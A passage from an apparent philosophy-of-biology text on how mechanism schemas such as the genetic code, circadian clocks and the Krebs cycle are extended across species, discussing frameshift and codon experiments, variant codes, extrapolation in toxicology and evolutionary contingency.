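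To find the length of a codon, Crick, Barnett and colleagues (1961), in *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins*, added and removed bases in a gene of the virus T4, which infects *E. coli*. They could not see the bases. They relied on a strain of *E. coli* in which the virus grows only if the gene works, and on chemicals that they believed cause the gain or loss of a base. The reasoning is easier to follow with English words of three letters:

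THE OLD CAT SAW THE DOG

If we add an X after the first word and go on dividing the letters into threes, everything after it turns to nonsense:

THE XOL DCA TSA WTH EDO G

Removing a letter a little further on, here the A of CAT, restores the rest of the sentence:

THE XOL DCT SAW THE DOG

Two added letters don't restore it, but three do:

THE XOL DXC XAT SAW THE DOG

Crick and his colleagues labelled about eighty mutants plus or minus, without knowing which sign meant an added base. They combined two mutants of the same sign in 14 cases, and the gene failed in all of them, as expected. They also combined a plus with a minus in 28 cases. They predicted that the gene would work in 19 of these and fail in 9, because the garbled stretch between the two changes sometimes contains a codon that the virus cannot tolerate, such as a stop. All 28 predictions were correct. When they put three mutants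 of the same sign into one gene, it worked in all six cases, so a codon was three bases long, or a multiple of three.

One of these six cases turned out not to support the conclusion. Losick (2025), in *Revisiting a Breathtaking Publication in the History of Molecular Biology*, points to DNA sequences that Larry Gold and his colleagues published in 1987. In the triple mutant made from three minuses, one change had added two bases and each of the others had removed one. The sum is zero, so the gene would have worked with codons of any length. Losick supports the argument instead with one of the pairs, which combined the mutant that had gained two bases with one that had gained a single base. The gene worked in that pair. A net gain of three bases restores the reading only if three is a whole number of codons, which excludes codons of four, five or six. The other five triples all include the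 original mutant, which nobody has been able to find and sequence. The theory survived the loss of the triple made from three minuses, although Brenner had once called it a "house of cards" that would collapse if anyone removed a part.

### Poly-U

The frameshift experiments did not reveal which amino acid any codon specified. Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei had identified the first one earlier in 1961, at the National Institutes of Health near Washington. They used an extract of *E. coli* that made protein only when they added RNA, and one of the RNAs they tried was poly-U, an artificial chain of only U bases. Sharrer, in *Nirenberg's Genetic Code Chart, 1961-66*, describes the test that Matthaei set up on 27 May, with 20 tubes each containing a different labelled amino acid. The tube with labelled phenylalanine produced radioactive protein.

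*The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli* (Nirenberg and Matthaei, 1961) reported that poly-U, an RNA chain of U alone, greatly increased the amount of radioactive phenylalanine built into protein. In one experiment, the protein gave 44 counts a minute per milligram without poly-U and 39,800 with it. Chains of A or C alone had no effect on phenylalanine, and poly-U had little effect on the other amino acids. The product also behaved like a chain of pure phenylalanine, which dissolves in very few solvents. Nirenberg and Matthaei did not yet know whether one U or several stood for phenylalanine. They were also lucky that their extract worked with poly-U, which has no start codon. Later work showed that the extract contained enough magnesium for ribosomes to begin without one.

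In *Deciphering the genetic code*, Nirenberg (2004) divides the rest of the work into two stages. In the first, biochemists used RNA with its bases in random order. If an RNA contains three times as much U as G, the codon UUU should make up (3/4)³ = 27/64 of all codons, and GUU, UGU and UUG should each make up 9/64. An amino acid that enters the protein about a third as often as phenylalanine therefore probably has a codon with two U's and one G. But valine, cysteine and leucine all have such a codon, and this method cannot show which codon belongs to which amino acid.

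The second stage determined the order of the bases in each codon. In *RNA Codewords and Protein Synthesis*, Nirenberg and Leder (1964) mixed ribosomes with pieces of RNA only three bases long. UUU made the transfer RNA for phenylalanine stick to the ribosomes, AAA did the same for lysine and CCC for proline, while pieces of two bases had no effect. Har Gobind Khorana's group made long RNAs with known repeats. UCUCUC… produced a chain in which serine and leucine alternate. This ruled out codons of two, four or six bases, because every codon in this RNA would then be the same and the chain would contain only one amino acid. By 1966 biochemists had worked out the meaning of nearly all 64 codons.

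### Exchanging parts

Almost all of these codons were identified using extracts of *E. coli*. Crick (1963) remarked in *On the Genetic Code* that, with a few small exceptions, all organisms build their proteins from the same 20 amino acids and their nucleic acids from the same four bases. But organisms could share these components and use different codes, so he still had to ask whether the code was the same in all of them.

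Nirenberg and Matthaei had already added RNA from other organisms to their bacterial extract. Yeast RNA raised the uptake of labelled valine from 42 counts to 430, and RNA from tobacco mosaic virus raised it to 872. This shows that bacterial ribosomes can use foreign RNA as a template, but not that they make the right protein from it, because an extract that misread every codon would also take up valine.

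Haemoglobin allowed a better test because biochemists could readily identify it. In 1961 Günter von Ehrenstein and Fritz Lipmann added *E. coli* transfer RNA, loaded with labelled amino acid, to ribosomes from immature rabbit red blood cells. The ribosomes came with their own messenger RNA, and they built the labelled amino acid into haemoglobin. This showed that bacterial transfer RNA could work with a rabbit's ribosomes and messenger RNA.

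This result, and every other exchange of transfer RNA, depends on the adaptor idea. If the messenger or the ribosome recognised the amino acid, it would hardly matter where the transfer RNA came from. In *On the role of soluble ribonucleic acid in coding for amino acids*, Chapeville and colleagues (1962) tested the idea directly. They let bacterial enzymes attach cysteine to its transfer RNA, then used a nickel catalyst to remove the sulphur. This turned the cysteine into alanine, still bonded to the transfer RNA for cysteine. When they used a messenger of U and G, which contains a codon for cysteine but none for alanine, the alanine went into the protein. A Macmillan textbook shows a control beside this result, in which alanine on its own transfer RNA hardly went in at all. Von Ehrenstein, Weisblum and Benzer (1963), in *The Function of sRNA as Amino Acid Adaptor in the Synthesis of Hemoglobin*,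 obtained the same result with a natural protein.

The ribosome, then, does not check the amino acid, which also implies that the code could vary. An altered transfer RNA, or an enzyme that attached a different amino acid to a transfer RNA, would change the meaning of a codon, and the cell's ribosomes would work as before.

In 1967 Richard Marshall, Thomas Caskey and Nirenberg looked for such differences. They ran the test with three-base pieces of RNA on transfer RNA from *E. coli*, the clawed toad *Xenopus* and guinea pig liver. The codons had almost identical meanings in all three species, although the transfer RNAs differed between species in how strongly they responded to some codons. The ancestors of bacteria and animals separated billions of years ago, so the agreement was impressive. But three species are a small sample, two of them were vertebrates, and the test could miss a variant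 confined to one compartment of the cell.

Animal messengers took longer to test because they were hard to purify. By 1969 biochemists had used mouse messenger to make a mouse globin chain in an extract of rabbit cells. In *Rabbit Haemoglobin Synthesis in Frog Cells*, Lane, Marbaix and Gurdon (1971) used living cells of a more distant species, the frog *Xenopus*. They injected several kinds of RNA from young rabbit red blood cells into its egg cells, which do not normally make haemoglobin. The egg cells made it only when injected with the fraction thought to be the messenger, or with ribosomes that still had messenger on them. They identified the product in four ways, including cutting it with an enzyme and comparing the fragments. The frog cell evidently had everything it needed to translate a rabbit gene. *Synthesis of α and β Chains of Rabbit Hemoglobin* (1971) reports that an extract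 of tumour cells could do so too.

Animals and bacteria share only part of the mechanism. They read codons the same way, but bacteria don't recognise the signals with which animal cells start to copy a gene and translate its messenger. In 1977 Keiichi Itakura, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues got *E. coli* to make somatostatin, a human hormone 14 amino acids long, from a gene they had built chemically. They had to insert it into a bacterial gene, which supplied start signals that *E. coli* recognises.

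### Two central dogmas

People use the name "central dogma" for two different claims. Watson's diagram shows the route by which cells make protein, from DNA to RNA to protein. Crick's older claim only rules out some transfers of information. Bioinformatics Home's *Deciphering the genetic code* quotes his wording: "Once information has got into a protein it can't get out again." By information he meant the sequence of the amino acids. There are nine possible transfers of sequence among DNA, RNA and protein, counting copies of a molecule into its own kind, and Crick excluded the three that begin with protein.

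Some RNA viruses, such as poliovirus, copy RNA directly into RNA and never use DNA. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore each found reverse transcriptase, the enzyme with which retroviruses copy their RNA into DNA, and the journal *Nature* announced that the central dogma had been reversed. Crick replied that he had never said RNA could not be copied into DNA, and his wording from the 1950s confirms this. The discovery did show that Watson's diagram was incomplete. Human cells also copy RNA into DNA, using a related enzyme, telomerase, which extends the ends of chromosomes by copying a short piece of RNA.

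Darden describes how reverse transcriptase also gave biologists a new part to use in hypothetical mechanisms. In 1988 John Cairns and his colleagues suggested that bacteria under stress might select RNAs that had proved useful and copy them back into DNA. Later experiments showed that the enzyme was not involved in the mutations they were trying to explain. Even if their suggestion had been right, Crick's claim would have survived, because the sequence would have passed to DNA from RNA, not from protein.

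Other discoveries come closer to contradicting Crick's claim. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other copies of the same protein misfold. It passes on its shape but does not change their sequence of amino acids. Some bacteria make short chains of amino acids, including the antibiotic gramicidin S, without messenger RNA or ribosomes. A large enzyme adds the amino acids one after another, and the order of its sections determines their order in the chain. The enzyme is a protein that determines a sequence, but its own sequence is not copied. Watson's diagram does not include this process, which contradicts Crick's claim only if "information" has a broader meaning than the one he gave it.

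Splicing left Watson's arrows and Crick's claim intact but made the schema harder to fill in. In 1977 groups led by Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts studied a virus that infects human cells and found that its messenger RNAs match several separate stretches of the virus's DNA. The cell copies the whole region into RNA, cuts out the parts between those stretches and joins the rest. Biologists soon found that most animal and plant genes are interrupted like this. The human beta-globin gene is about 1,600 bases long, but only 438 of them specify the 146 amino acids of the finished chain, and two long interruptions separate these into three groups. A biologist can fill in the schema for most bacterial genes by reading straight along the DNA three bases at a time, but for an interrupted gene she also has to know where the cell cuts the RNA. Many genes yield several proteins because the cell can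 cut their RNA in more than one way.

### Other codes

Neither version of the central dogma includes the codon table, so a change in the table is compatible with both. It does contradict the belief, which many biologists held by the 1970s, that all organisms share one code.

In 1979 Bart Barrell, Alan Bankier and Jacques Drouin, in Cambridge, compared a gene from human mitochondria, which have a little DNA of their own, with the corresponding protein from cow heart. In several places where the cow protein had tryptophan, the human gene had the codon UGA, which normally ends the protein chain. Because the human and cow proteins are closely similar, the three concluded that UGA means tryptophan in human mitochondria. They also suggested that AUA means methionine there instead of isoleucine. Human mitochondria make only 13 proteins, so a new codon meaning could do little damage. Mitochondria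 looked like a special case until 1985, when biologists reported that a *Mycoplasma* bacterium also uses UGA for tryptophan, and that ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, use UAA and UAG for glutamine in the genes of the nucleus.

Yekaterina Shulgina and Sean Eddy extended the comparison to more than 250,000 genomes of bacteria and archaea in 2021. Their program translates a genome in every possible reading frame, aligns the results with families of known proteins, and works out which amino acid most often appears where a given codon occurs. They found five new variants, all in bacteria and all affecting codons that normally mean arginine. That is very few for a search of that size, though the count may be somewhat low because the program can miss a change in a codon that a genome seldom uses. The variants are predicted from DNA, and confirming them requires measuring the proteins.

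All these organisms still use messengers, transfer RNA, ribosomes and codons of three bases. Biologists could therefore treat the codon table as a part that varies, much as physiologists treated the constants of the squid equations, except that the standard table is right for nearly every organism. In a few cases no table of 64 entries is enough, because the meaning of a codon depends on where it is. In 2016 two groups reported that the ciliate *Condylostoma magnum* also uses all three stop codons for amino acids, and that ribosomes stop at them only near the end of the messenger. Similarly, in about 25 human genes the stop codon UGA specifies a rare amino acid, selenocysteine, if the messenger also contains a particular folded stretch of RNA.

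In 2023 Jamie McGowan and his colleagues described a ciliate from a pond in Oxford in which UAA means lysine and UAG means glutamate, although in other species these two codons had nearly always changed together and to the same amino acid. Public databases now number the known codes, and anyone who submits a genome has to state which one applies. Most organisms use number 1, the standard code. Whoever submits a newly discovered ciliate's genome first has to compare its genes with known proteins, as Barrell and his colleagues did with a cow protein.

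## How far does shared ancestry justify carrying a mechanism to a new species?

A biologist who compares a new ciliate's genome with known proteins expects matches because the ciliate and the other species inherited their genes from a shared ancestor. Bechtel (2009), in *Generalization and Discovery by Assuming Conserved Mechanisms*, describes how biologists extend this reasoning from single genes to whole mechanisms. They provisionally assume that related species have kept the parts of an ancestor's mechanism, what those parts do and how they are organised. They then look for differences, because evolution also changes mechanisms.

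How strongly shared ancestry supports carrying a mechanism to a new species depends on where the known cases are on the family tree. Flies and mice last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago. If both have a mechanism built from related genes, that ancestor, from which fish also descend, probably had it too, and a fish without it must have lost it. A mechanism known only from mice and rats gives much less reason to expect it in fish, because it could have arisen after the ancestors of fish and rodents separated. Even in the first case, we need some reason to think that species rarely lose or alter the mechanism.

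### Why the genetic code resists change

*The Origin of the Genetic Code* (Crick, 1968) gives the best-known reason why the code rarely changes. A change in a codon's meaning alters every protein whose gene contains that codon, whereas a mutation in one gene usually alters only one protein. The roughly 4,300 protein-coding genes of *E. coli* contain about 1.3 million codons, so an average codon occurs some 20,000 times. A few of the changes might be harmless or even useful, but so many at once would almost certainly kill the cell. In human mitochondria, where biologists found the first variant code, an average codon occurs only about 60 times.

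Crick called this the frozen accident theory. The pairings of codons and amino acids are an accident because they could have been different, and they are frozen because changing them now would do cells too much harm. That harm explains why the code stays the same within a lineage. To explain why it is the same in nearly all organisms, Crick also had to assume that they all descend from a single interbreeding population.

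The main rival in 1968 was the stereochemical theory, championed by Carl Woese. It held that each amino acid has its codons because the two fit together chemically. The code would then be the same in any organism that used these molecules, related or not. Crick thought this unlikely. In a mutant *E. coli*, the enzyme still attached tyrosine to a tyrosine transfer RNA whose anticodon had changed. Weaker versions of the theory survive. Nunes Palmeira, Pomiankowski and Lane describe Woese's idea that slight chemical affinities biased the earliest translation. Such a bias could have influenced which code became established without holding it in place today.

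A third explanation is that natural selection favored a code that limits the damage from mutations and misreading. Similar amino acids tend to have similar codons. For example, all codons with U in the middle specify amino acids that repel water, so a mistake in the first or third base often replaces one such amino acid with another. In 1998 Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the standard code with a million random ones, made by shuffling the amino acids among the existing groups of codons. By their measure, only one of the million limited the damage from errors better than the standard code.

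Crick had doubted that this advantage was large enough to shape the code, and he explained the pattern differently. Early cells probably used only a few amino acids. A new amino acid would do the least harm by taking over some codons from a chemically similar older one, so related amino acids would end up with related codons. Freeland and Hurst's result is compatible with both accounts. It also doesn't explain why all organisms have the same code. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to distribute 20 amino acids among 20 groups of codons. If one in a million of these is better than ours, there are more than two trillion better codes, and nothing would lead separate lineages to the same one.

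Crick admitted that his theory was so accommodating that it could loosely explain anything, but it has since passed a fairly direct test. In 2019 Jason Chin's group in Cambridge built an *E. coli* genome in which they had replaced 18,214 occurrences of two serine codons and a stop codon with other codons of the same meaning. Two years later, they removed the transfer RNAs that read those serine codons and reassigned the codons to artificial amino acids. The bacteria survived, so the genes that relied on the old meanings, rather than chemistry, had kept them fixed, as Crick supposed.

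Few mechanisms are as firmly fixed as the genetic code. A component involved in fewer processes can change with less damage, so shared ancestry should be a weaker reason to expect it to work the same way in another species. The daily clock of animals is a good test because some of its components kept their roles as species diverged and others did not.

### From fruit fly to mouse

Circadian rhythms are roughly 24-hour cycles in sleep, body temperature and much else that continue in constant darkness. Fruit flies emerge from their pupal cases around dawn, even in the dark. In 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer found mutant flies with a short cycle, a long cycle or none, and traced all three mutations to one gene, *period* or *per*. (By convention, italics mean a gene and capitals mean its protein.)

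In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash found that messenger RNA from the gene *per* rises and falls daily, and that the protein PER follows about eight hours later. They proposed a feedback loop in which PER builds up, enters the nucleus and shuts down its own gene. As PER breaks down, the gene becomes active again. The delay between making PER and shutting down the gene keeps the level cycling instead of settling at a steady value.

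PER cannot bind to DNA, so the explanation of the loop lacked a step. In 1994 researchers found a second fly gene, *timeless* (*tim*), whose protein joins PER and allows it to enter the nucleus. But TIM cannot bind to DNA either. Biologists suspected that PER disables a protein that switches *per* on.

A laboratory studying mutant mice with abnormal rhythms identified the gene *Clock* in 1994 and cloned it in 1997. Its protein, CLOCK, works with another, BMAL1, and the mouse pair can bind to the stretch of DNA that controls the gene *per* in flies. Fly researchers then looked for a *Clock* gene in flies and found it in 1998. By then others had found counterparts of *per* in mice and humans. The protein made by mouse *per* was about 44% identical to the fly's. Mice have three *per* genes, and they keep their rhythm if they lose one but not if they lose both *Per1* and *Per2*.

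The assumption of conservation had worked in both directions, but it began to fail with the fly gene *tim*. Mice have a similar gene, and its protein can bind to PER, but its level does not cycle in constant conditions. Light raises that level in mice, whereas it lowers the level of TIM in flies.

The function of the protein CRY was harder to carry over from flies to mice. In flies, CRY absorbs blue light and resets the clock to match day and night. Mice have two CRY proteins, and researchers at first assumed that these did the same job. Some mice without CRY2 failed to reset to light, as expected, but they also had longer cycles in total darkness, where a light sensor should make no difference. In 1999 another group found that mice with neither protein lose their rhythm completely in the dark. CRY was part of the clock itself, and experiments on cultured cells showed that it blocks CLOCK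 and BMAL1, which gives it the role in mice that TIM has in flies.

Biologists then had to find what resets the mouse's clock. In 1998 Ignacio Provencio and colleagues discovered a candidate, the light-sensitive protein melanopsin, in the pigment cells of a frog, and two years later they reported it in the inner retina of mammals. It occurs in the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain's clock. Mice without melanopsin reset their clocks less well, and mice that also lack working rods and cones, the eye's other light sensors, do not reset them at all.

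| Role | Fruit fly | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Switches on the *per* genes | CLOCK and a relative of BMAL1 | CLOCK and BMAL1 |
| Blocks that switch | PER with TIM | PER with CRY |
| Resets the clock to light | CRY | melanopsin, with help from rods and cones |

Bechtel concludes that the assumption of conservation is most useful when it partly fails. When a gene has survived but changed roles, researchers have two specific questions to answer: what now performs its old role, and what happened to the part that used to perform its new one? The fly schema gave researchers a list of roles, so they knew that something in the mouse had to detect light. Without it, the odd result in CRY2 mutants would have been much harder to interpret.

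He chose a case in which the assumption worked, so we can't infer from it how often the assumption works. In this case, ancestry was a good guide to which genes mice would have and to the feedback loop, but a poorer guide to what each protein does. For example, a biologist who relied only on CRY's sequence would have assigned the protein the wrong role.

The fruit fly has probably lost a clock part that earlier insects shared with mammals, so the differences in the table don't show that the fly's clock is the original and the mouse's a modification. In 2005 Haisun Zhu, Steven Reppert and colleagues found that the monarch butterfly has two CRY proteins, one that responds to light as in the fly and one that blocks CLOCK as in the mouse. Honeybees have only the second kind and lack *tim*. Mammalian *Tim* seems to correspond to another fly gene, *timeout*, rather than to fly *tim*. Geneticists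 had used fruit flies because they are easy to breed and mutate, and that gives no reason to expect their clock to be typical of insects.

### Evolution also predicts differences

LaFollette and Shanks (1996), in *Causal Disanalogy I*, argue that evolutionary theory leads us to expect differences as well as similarities in how the bodies of rats and humans work, because the two lineages have adapted to different conditions. The organs within each body also depend on one another, so a change in one tends to force changes elsewhere. A shared function is also poor evidence of a shared mechanism. For example, humans dispose of waste nitrogen as urea dissolved in water, while birds, which would be weighed down by the water, turn it into solid uric acid.

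Cyanobacteria and fruit flies both have daily rhythms. In 2005, Takao Kondo's group made three cyanobacterial proteins keep a 24-hour rhythm in a test tube, with no genes present. These proteins are not related to the fly's PER and TIM, so it would be wrong to infer from the rhythm alone that cyanobacteria use the fly's mechanism.

LaFollette and Shanks mainly discuss drug and safety tests, in which researchers measure an effect in one species and predict it in another. They argue that the prediction is secure only if the two species have no differences that affect the outcome. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes a case that supports them. In the 1970s, Akira Endo and his colleagues in Japan tested compactin, the first statin, on rats. Statins block an enzyme that cells need to make cholesterol. Compactin barely affected the rats' cholesterol because their livers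 made more of the enzyme to compensate. The company nearly abandoned the drug, which turned out to work in dogs and monkeys.

A mechanism can fail to carry over even between close relatives. The drug TGN1412 stimulates immune cells by binding to a receptor called CD28, and the part of CD28 outside the cell has the same sequence in humans and in the monkeys used to test the drug. In a 2006 trial, six volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in monkeys, and all six became gravely ill as their immune systems overreacted. One proposed explanation is that the immune cells that overreacted in the volunteers have counterparts in monkeys that lack CD28.

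Baker's yeast is a far more distant relative of humans than rats or monkeys are, but it has helped researchers study statins. It has two versions of the gene for the enzyme that statins block, though it uses the pathway to make ergosterol instead of cholesterol. In 2013 a group compared yeast that had one of its own versions with yeast that had the human gene, and found that statins increased the activity of many genes in this pathway and others, as they do in cultured human cells. Yeast has no arteries or blood cholesterol, so researchers could not have used it to predict whether a statin prevents heart disease.

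LaFollette and Shanks are therefore right about outcomes that depend on the whole body. Their argument is weaker against the schemas of cell biology, which usually concern a few parts and the steps between them. LaFollette and Shanks accept that basic research may suffer less from differences between species, and sometimes even exploits them. Whether two species share the steps behind a prediction matters more than how closely they are related.

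### The extrapolator's circle

Finding out whether those steps are the same seems to require studying the new species, which would leave nothing to extrapolate. Daniel Steel, from whom Craver and Kaiser took their procedure, calls this the extrapolator's circle. LaFollette and Shanks make much the same complaint about animal tests, arguing that only extensive tests on humans could show that an animal was a good enough model.

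Steel's 2008 book recommends comparing only the stages of a mechanism that are likely to differ between species. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds that grow on nuts and grain. It causes liver cancer in rats but hardly any in mice, so the two animals support opposite predictions for humans. In all three species, the liver first turns aflatoxin into a reactive compound that can damage DNA. The species differ in the next stage, where the liver disposes of the compound. Mice have an enzyme that does this very quickly, while rats and humans have much less of this activity. Biochemists could check this with human liver tissue, without giving anyone the poison. The rat was the better model, and in 1992 a study in Shanghai found more liver cancer among men whose urine contained traces of aflatoxin.

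A comparison can be even shorter if the mechanism has a bottleneck, a stage through which every earlier effect must pass. Suppose that aflatoxin causes cancer only by damaging DNA in liver cells. A biologist who finds the same damage in human cells can then ignore differences in how the body absorbed and processed the poison. But she has to know that aflatoxin cannot cause cancer by another route. In the TGN1412 trial, researchers found that the receptor matched in monkeys and humans, but the drug acted in humans through cells that did not respond in monkeys.

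Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book, welcomes the approach but finds its conclusion weaker than it looks. Steel's formal argument shows that a cause has a positive effect in the new species if at least some members have an unblocked mechanism leading from the cause to the effect. The argument does not give the size of the effect, and it does not establish that the new species has the same mechanism, since different mechanisms can produce the same statistics. Russo also doubts that the method covers every extrapolation, because doctors often apply the result of a randomised trial to other patients without comparing mechanisms.

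The circle is still a smaller problem than it first appears. A few measurements in the new species can support a conclusion about a longer process, as those in human liver tissue did. But researchers need to know from other work which stages are worth checking. Toxicologists compared how livers dispose of poisons because earlier work had shown that these enzymes vary a great deal between mammals. They paid less attention to whether human and rat DNA have the same four bases. Steel's method therefore depends on earlier comparisons among related species, and it is riskier where nobody yet knows what tends to vary.

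### Could it have been otherwise?

Beatty (1995) raises a different objection, about the kind of generality biology can have. In *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, he argues that every general statement about living things is either a fact of mathematics, physics or chemistry, or a description of something that evolution happened to produce. The Krebs cycle is one of his examples. It is a chemical fact that certain enzymes, at a suitable temperature, convert citrate step by step into oxaloacetate. Oxygen-using organisms have those enzymes because evolution happened to produce them, and some use the glyoxylate shortcut instead.

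Evolutionary outcomes are contingent in two ways. A trait that natural selection once spread may become rare when conditions change. More seriously, evolution can reach different results from the same starting point under the same pressures, because mutations arise by chance and there is often more than one good solution. Beatty takes an example from Darwin, who believed that orchids had evolved from a common form and had all needed insects to cross-fertilise them. Different parts of the flower became lures or traps in different species.

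If Beatty is right, biologists should not expect a mechanism schema to hold without exception. He thinks this is why they so often argue about how widely a mechanism applies rather than whether it is correct. A schema with exceptions may still explain something. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, argues that a generalisation can explain if it continues to hold when someone intervenes to change the cause. For example, malonate should stop respiration in a tissue that depends on the Krebs cycle, whatever happens in other organisms. But this kind of stability concerns changes made to a given system, so a biologist can't use it to infer which other species have that system.

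Common descent can justify carrying a schema to a new species, and it matters more when the mechanism is contingent. If evolution could easily have produced another mechanism, two unrelated lineages would probably have different ones. A biologist would then have little reason to carry a schema from one species to another unless both inherited the mechanism from a common ancestor.

Some patterns hold without shared inheritance. *Laws of biological design* offers a counterexample to Beatty from viruses with roughly spherical shells. According to Donald Caspar and Aaron Klug's theory, such a shell has 60T protein units, where T = h² + hk + k² and h and k are whole numbers. If h and k are both 1, T is 3 and the shell has 180 units. Unrelated viruses can follow the rule because there are few ways to build a closed shell from identical pieces. Beatty could reply that this is geometry, not biology.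 The rule also has exceptions. For example, polyomaviruses arrange their shells as if T were 7 but have 360 units instead of 420. Still, the example of viral shells shows that a pattern can be widespread because there are few alternatives, in which case it is weak evidence of common ancestry.

### Did life arise only once?

Krebs overlooked this possibility when he inferred from the shared energy mechanism that it was very old and that life had a single origin. His reports from bacteria, peas and pigeons are evidence for a single origin only to the extent that this ratio is greater than 1:

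P(species share the mechanism | common ancestry) / P(species share the mechanism | separate origins)

The shared genetic code gives a very large likelihood ratio in favor of common ancestry if the pairing of codons with amino acids is largely accidental. Even if two separate origins used the same 20 amino acids and the same groups of codons, they would have about one chance in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of pairing them identically. If chemistry fixed every pairing, as a strict stereochemical theory holds, the codes would match regardless of ancestry. The ratio would then be about 1, and the shared code would not be evidence about ancestry.

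The Krebs cycle is a less clear case. Beatty reports that in the 1980s Krebs argued that other ways of oxidising acetic acid yield less energy. If so, natural selection could have favoured the cycle in several unrelated lineages. This explanation of why the cycle is so common weakens what Krebs had inferred from the same fact in 1953.

A family tree of species can mislead a biologist about a mechanism whose genes have moved between branches. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells. A pigeon's cycle runs in its mitochondria, and many of the cycle's enzymes probably came from those bacteria. The pigeon and *Azotobacter* could therefore share the cycle even if the last common ancestor of all life had only part of it.

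Even a proof of common ancestry would not show that life arose only once. Other forms may have arisen and died out, which is perhaps why Krebs wrote of life "in its present forms". Crick similarly asked why several versions of the genetic code had not survived, and he thought it rather glib to answer that the best one had outcompeted the others.

Biologists can use a mechanism as evidence of descent and then use descent to predict the mechanism in a new species without reasoning in a circle. Suppose a biochemist finds the cycle in pigeons, peas and *Azotobacter*, and infers that their common ancestor had it. She can reasonably predict it in yeast if she has another reason to think yeast descends from the same ancestor. Her reasoning would be circular if she counted yeast as a fourth case supporting her inference about the ancestor without testing it, or if her only reason for thinking yeast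 shares that ancestor was the assumption that it has the cycle.

Gene and protein sequences can supply the other reason. In 1977 Carl Woese and George Fox sorted organisms into broad groups by comparing the RNA in their ribosomes. This RNA has no role in the cycle, so a biochemist can use a tree built from it to predict which species have the cycle and then test them. Many different sequences can do the same job, so if two proteins match at far more positions than their shared function requires, inheritance from a common ancestor is a better explanation than similar needs.

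In 2010 Douglas Theobald used this idea to test whether all life is related. He compared 23 proteins found in bacteria, archaea and organisms with cell nuclei, and reported that a single ancestry was at least 10²⁸⁶⁰ times more probable than the closest alternative he considered. But Eugene Koonin and Yuri Wolf soon pointed out that he had started with proteins already known to be similar, and that his test would favour common ancestry even for sequences that had become similar in some other way. They still accepted common ancestry, because they thought there was ample other evidence for it.

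The evidence is also less independent for protein synthesis than for the Krebs cycle. Most of the genes that all organisms share help to make proteins, so a tree of all life depends heavily on parts of the mechanism whose spread it is supposed to explain. Biologists can still compare the parts of those genes that vary without affecting their function, but they can't replace that comparison by pointing out that every cell makes proteins.

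## Which conditions did the four cases share?

Shared ancestry alone can't explain why these four schemas spread so far. Pigeons, peas and bacteria have common ancestors, but many of their mechanisms differ. The table compares the four cases. For each, the dates run from an early account in one preparation to good evidence from other tissues or distant species, though other end points would also be reasonable.

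| | Krebs cycle | Action potential | Chemical synapse | Protein synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | minced pigeon muscle | squid giant axon | frog nerve and muscle | extracts of rat liver and *E. coli*, viruses of *E. coli* |
| What evolution conserved | most of the reactions, the closed loop less often | a circuit of ion currents and, in animals, a family of channels | release in packets, the calcium trigger, the proteins that fuse vesicles | ribosomes, transfer RNA, three-base codons and nearly all their meanings |
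| What the numbers did | showed that the steps ran fast enough | predicted the speed of an impulse | tested for packets | ruled out other codes |
| Main linking experiments | tracing carbon from fats into the cycle, finding the cycle in mitochondria | recording single channels, cloning their genes | putting a yeast protein into a mammalian extract, cutting proteins with toxins | using bacterial transfer RNA with rabbit ribosomes, rabbit messenger in frog eggs |
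| Time to extend | 16 years to animals, plants and some bacteria (1937–53) | 10 years to the heart (1962), 35 to a shared channel family (1987) | 2 years to the cat (1956), about 40 to proteins shared with yeast (1993) | 6 years from the first codon to a code shared by three species (1961–67) |
| Main exceptions | reversed and broken cycles | other ions and currents, a chemical step in *Chara* | electrical synapses, nitric oxide | variant codes |

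Some extensions were quick because a physiologist could repeat the original procedure on another tissue, as Boyd and Martin did with a cat's leg muscle. Evidence that the parts themselves were related took decades, mostly because it required gene cloning, which did not exist in the 1950s. How long each step took therefore depended on the available tools as well as on how general the mechanism is.

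### Were equations necessary?

Researchers used numbers differently in each case. Krebs used them to decide whether a route was fast enough. A route that is too slow can't be the main one, but the cell may still send most of its food another way even if the route is fast enough, so biochemists also wanted isotope evidence. Hodgkin and Huxley predicted a speed that they had not used to build their model. Del Castillo and Katz tested a distribution, and later physiologists could give up the Poisson formula while keeping the packets. The molecular biologists used numbers to rule out codes, which they could do without knowing how fast a ribosome works.

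All four cases included some quantitative check, but only the action potential needed equations to establish its main claim. Voltage and conductance affect each other, and because of this feedback nobody can tell from a diagram whether the parts will produce an impulse or just settle at a new steady level. The protein synthesis schema has the widest scope of the four, yet biologists extended it with little more than counting.

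The tests generalized better than the measured values did. Krebs's requirement that each step keep pace with respiration applies to any tissue, while the squid's maximum sodium conductance is specific to the squid. The codon table is the main exception, since most of its entries hold in almost all organisms.

### What linking experiments add

Two species may give the same result in an experiment but produce it through different mechanisms, as flies and cyanobacteria do with their daily rhythms. Linking experiments, which exchange parts between species, connect levels or join fields, can reduce doubt about whether the mechanism is shared.

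Exchanging parts between species tests whether a part from one works with the parts of another. Bacterial transfer RNA worked with a rabbit's ribosomes, so the surfaces where these molecules meet must have stayed compatible since the two lineages separated. Making haemoglobin again in a second rabbit extract would have given no evidence about bacteria. A failed exchange is harder to interpret, because the part may do the same job in its own species but not fit its new partners. Schemas can also spread without exchanges between species, as when biochemists extended the Krebs cycle mainly by measuring rates and following isotopes.

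Other experiments connect levels by showing which part fills a role that researchers had inferred from the behaviour of the whole. Recordings from single sodium channels, added together, reproduced the smooth current of a whole cell. More recordings from whole axons would have measured the current more accurately but would not have shown what the ions passed through. Connecting levels can also suggest where else to look for a mechanism. In 1949 Eugene Kennedy and Albert Lehninger reported that isolated mitochondria from rat liver could run the Krebs cycle, which gave biochemists a reason to expect it in other cells with mitochondria.

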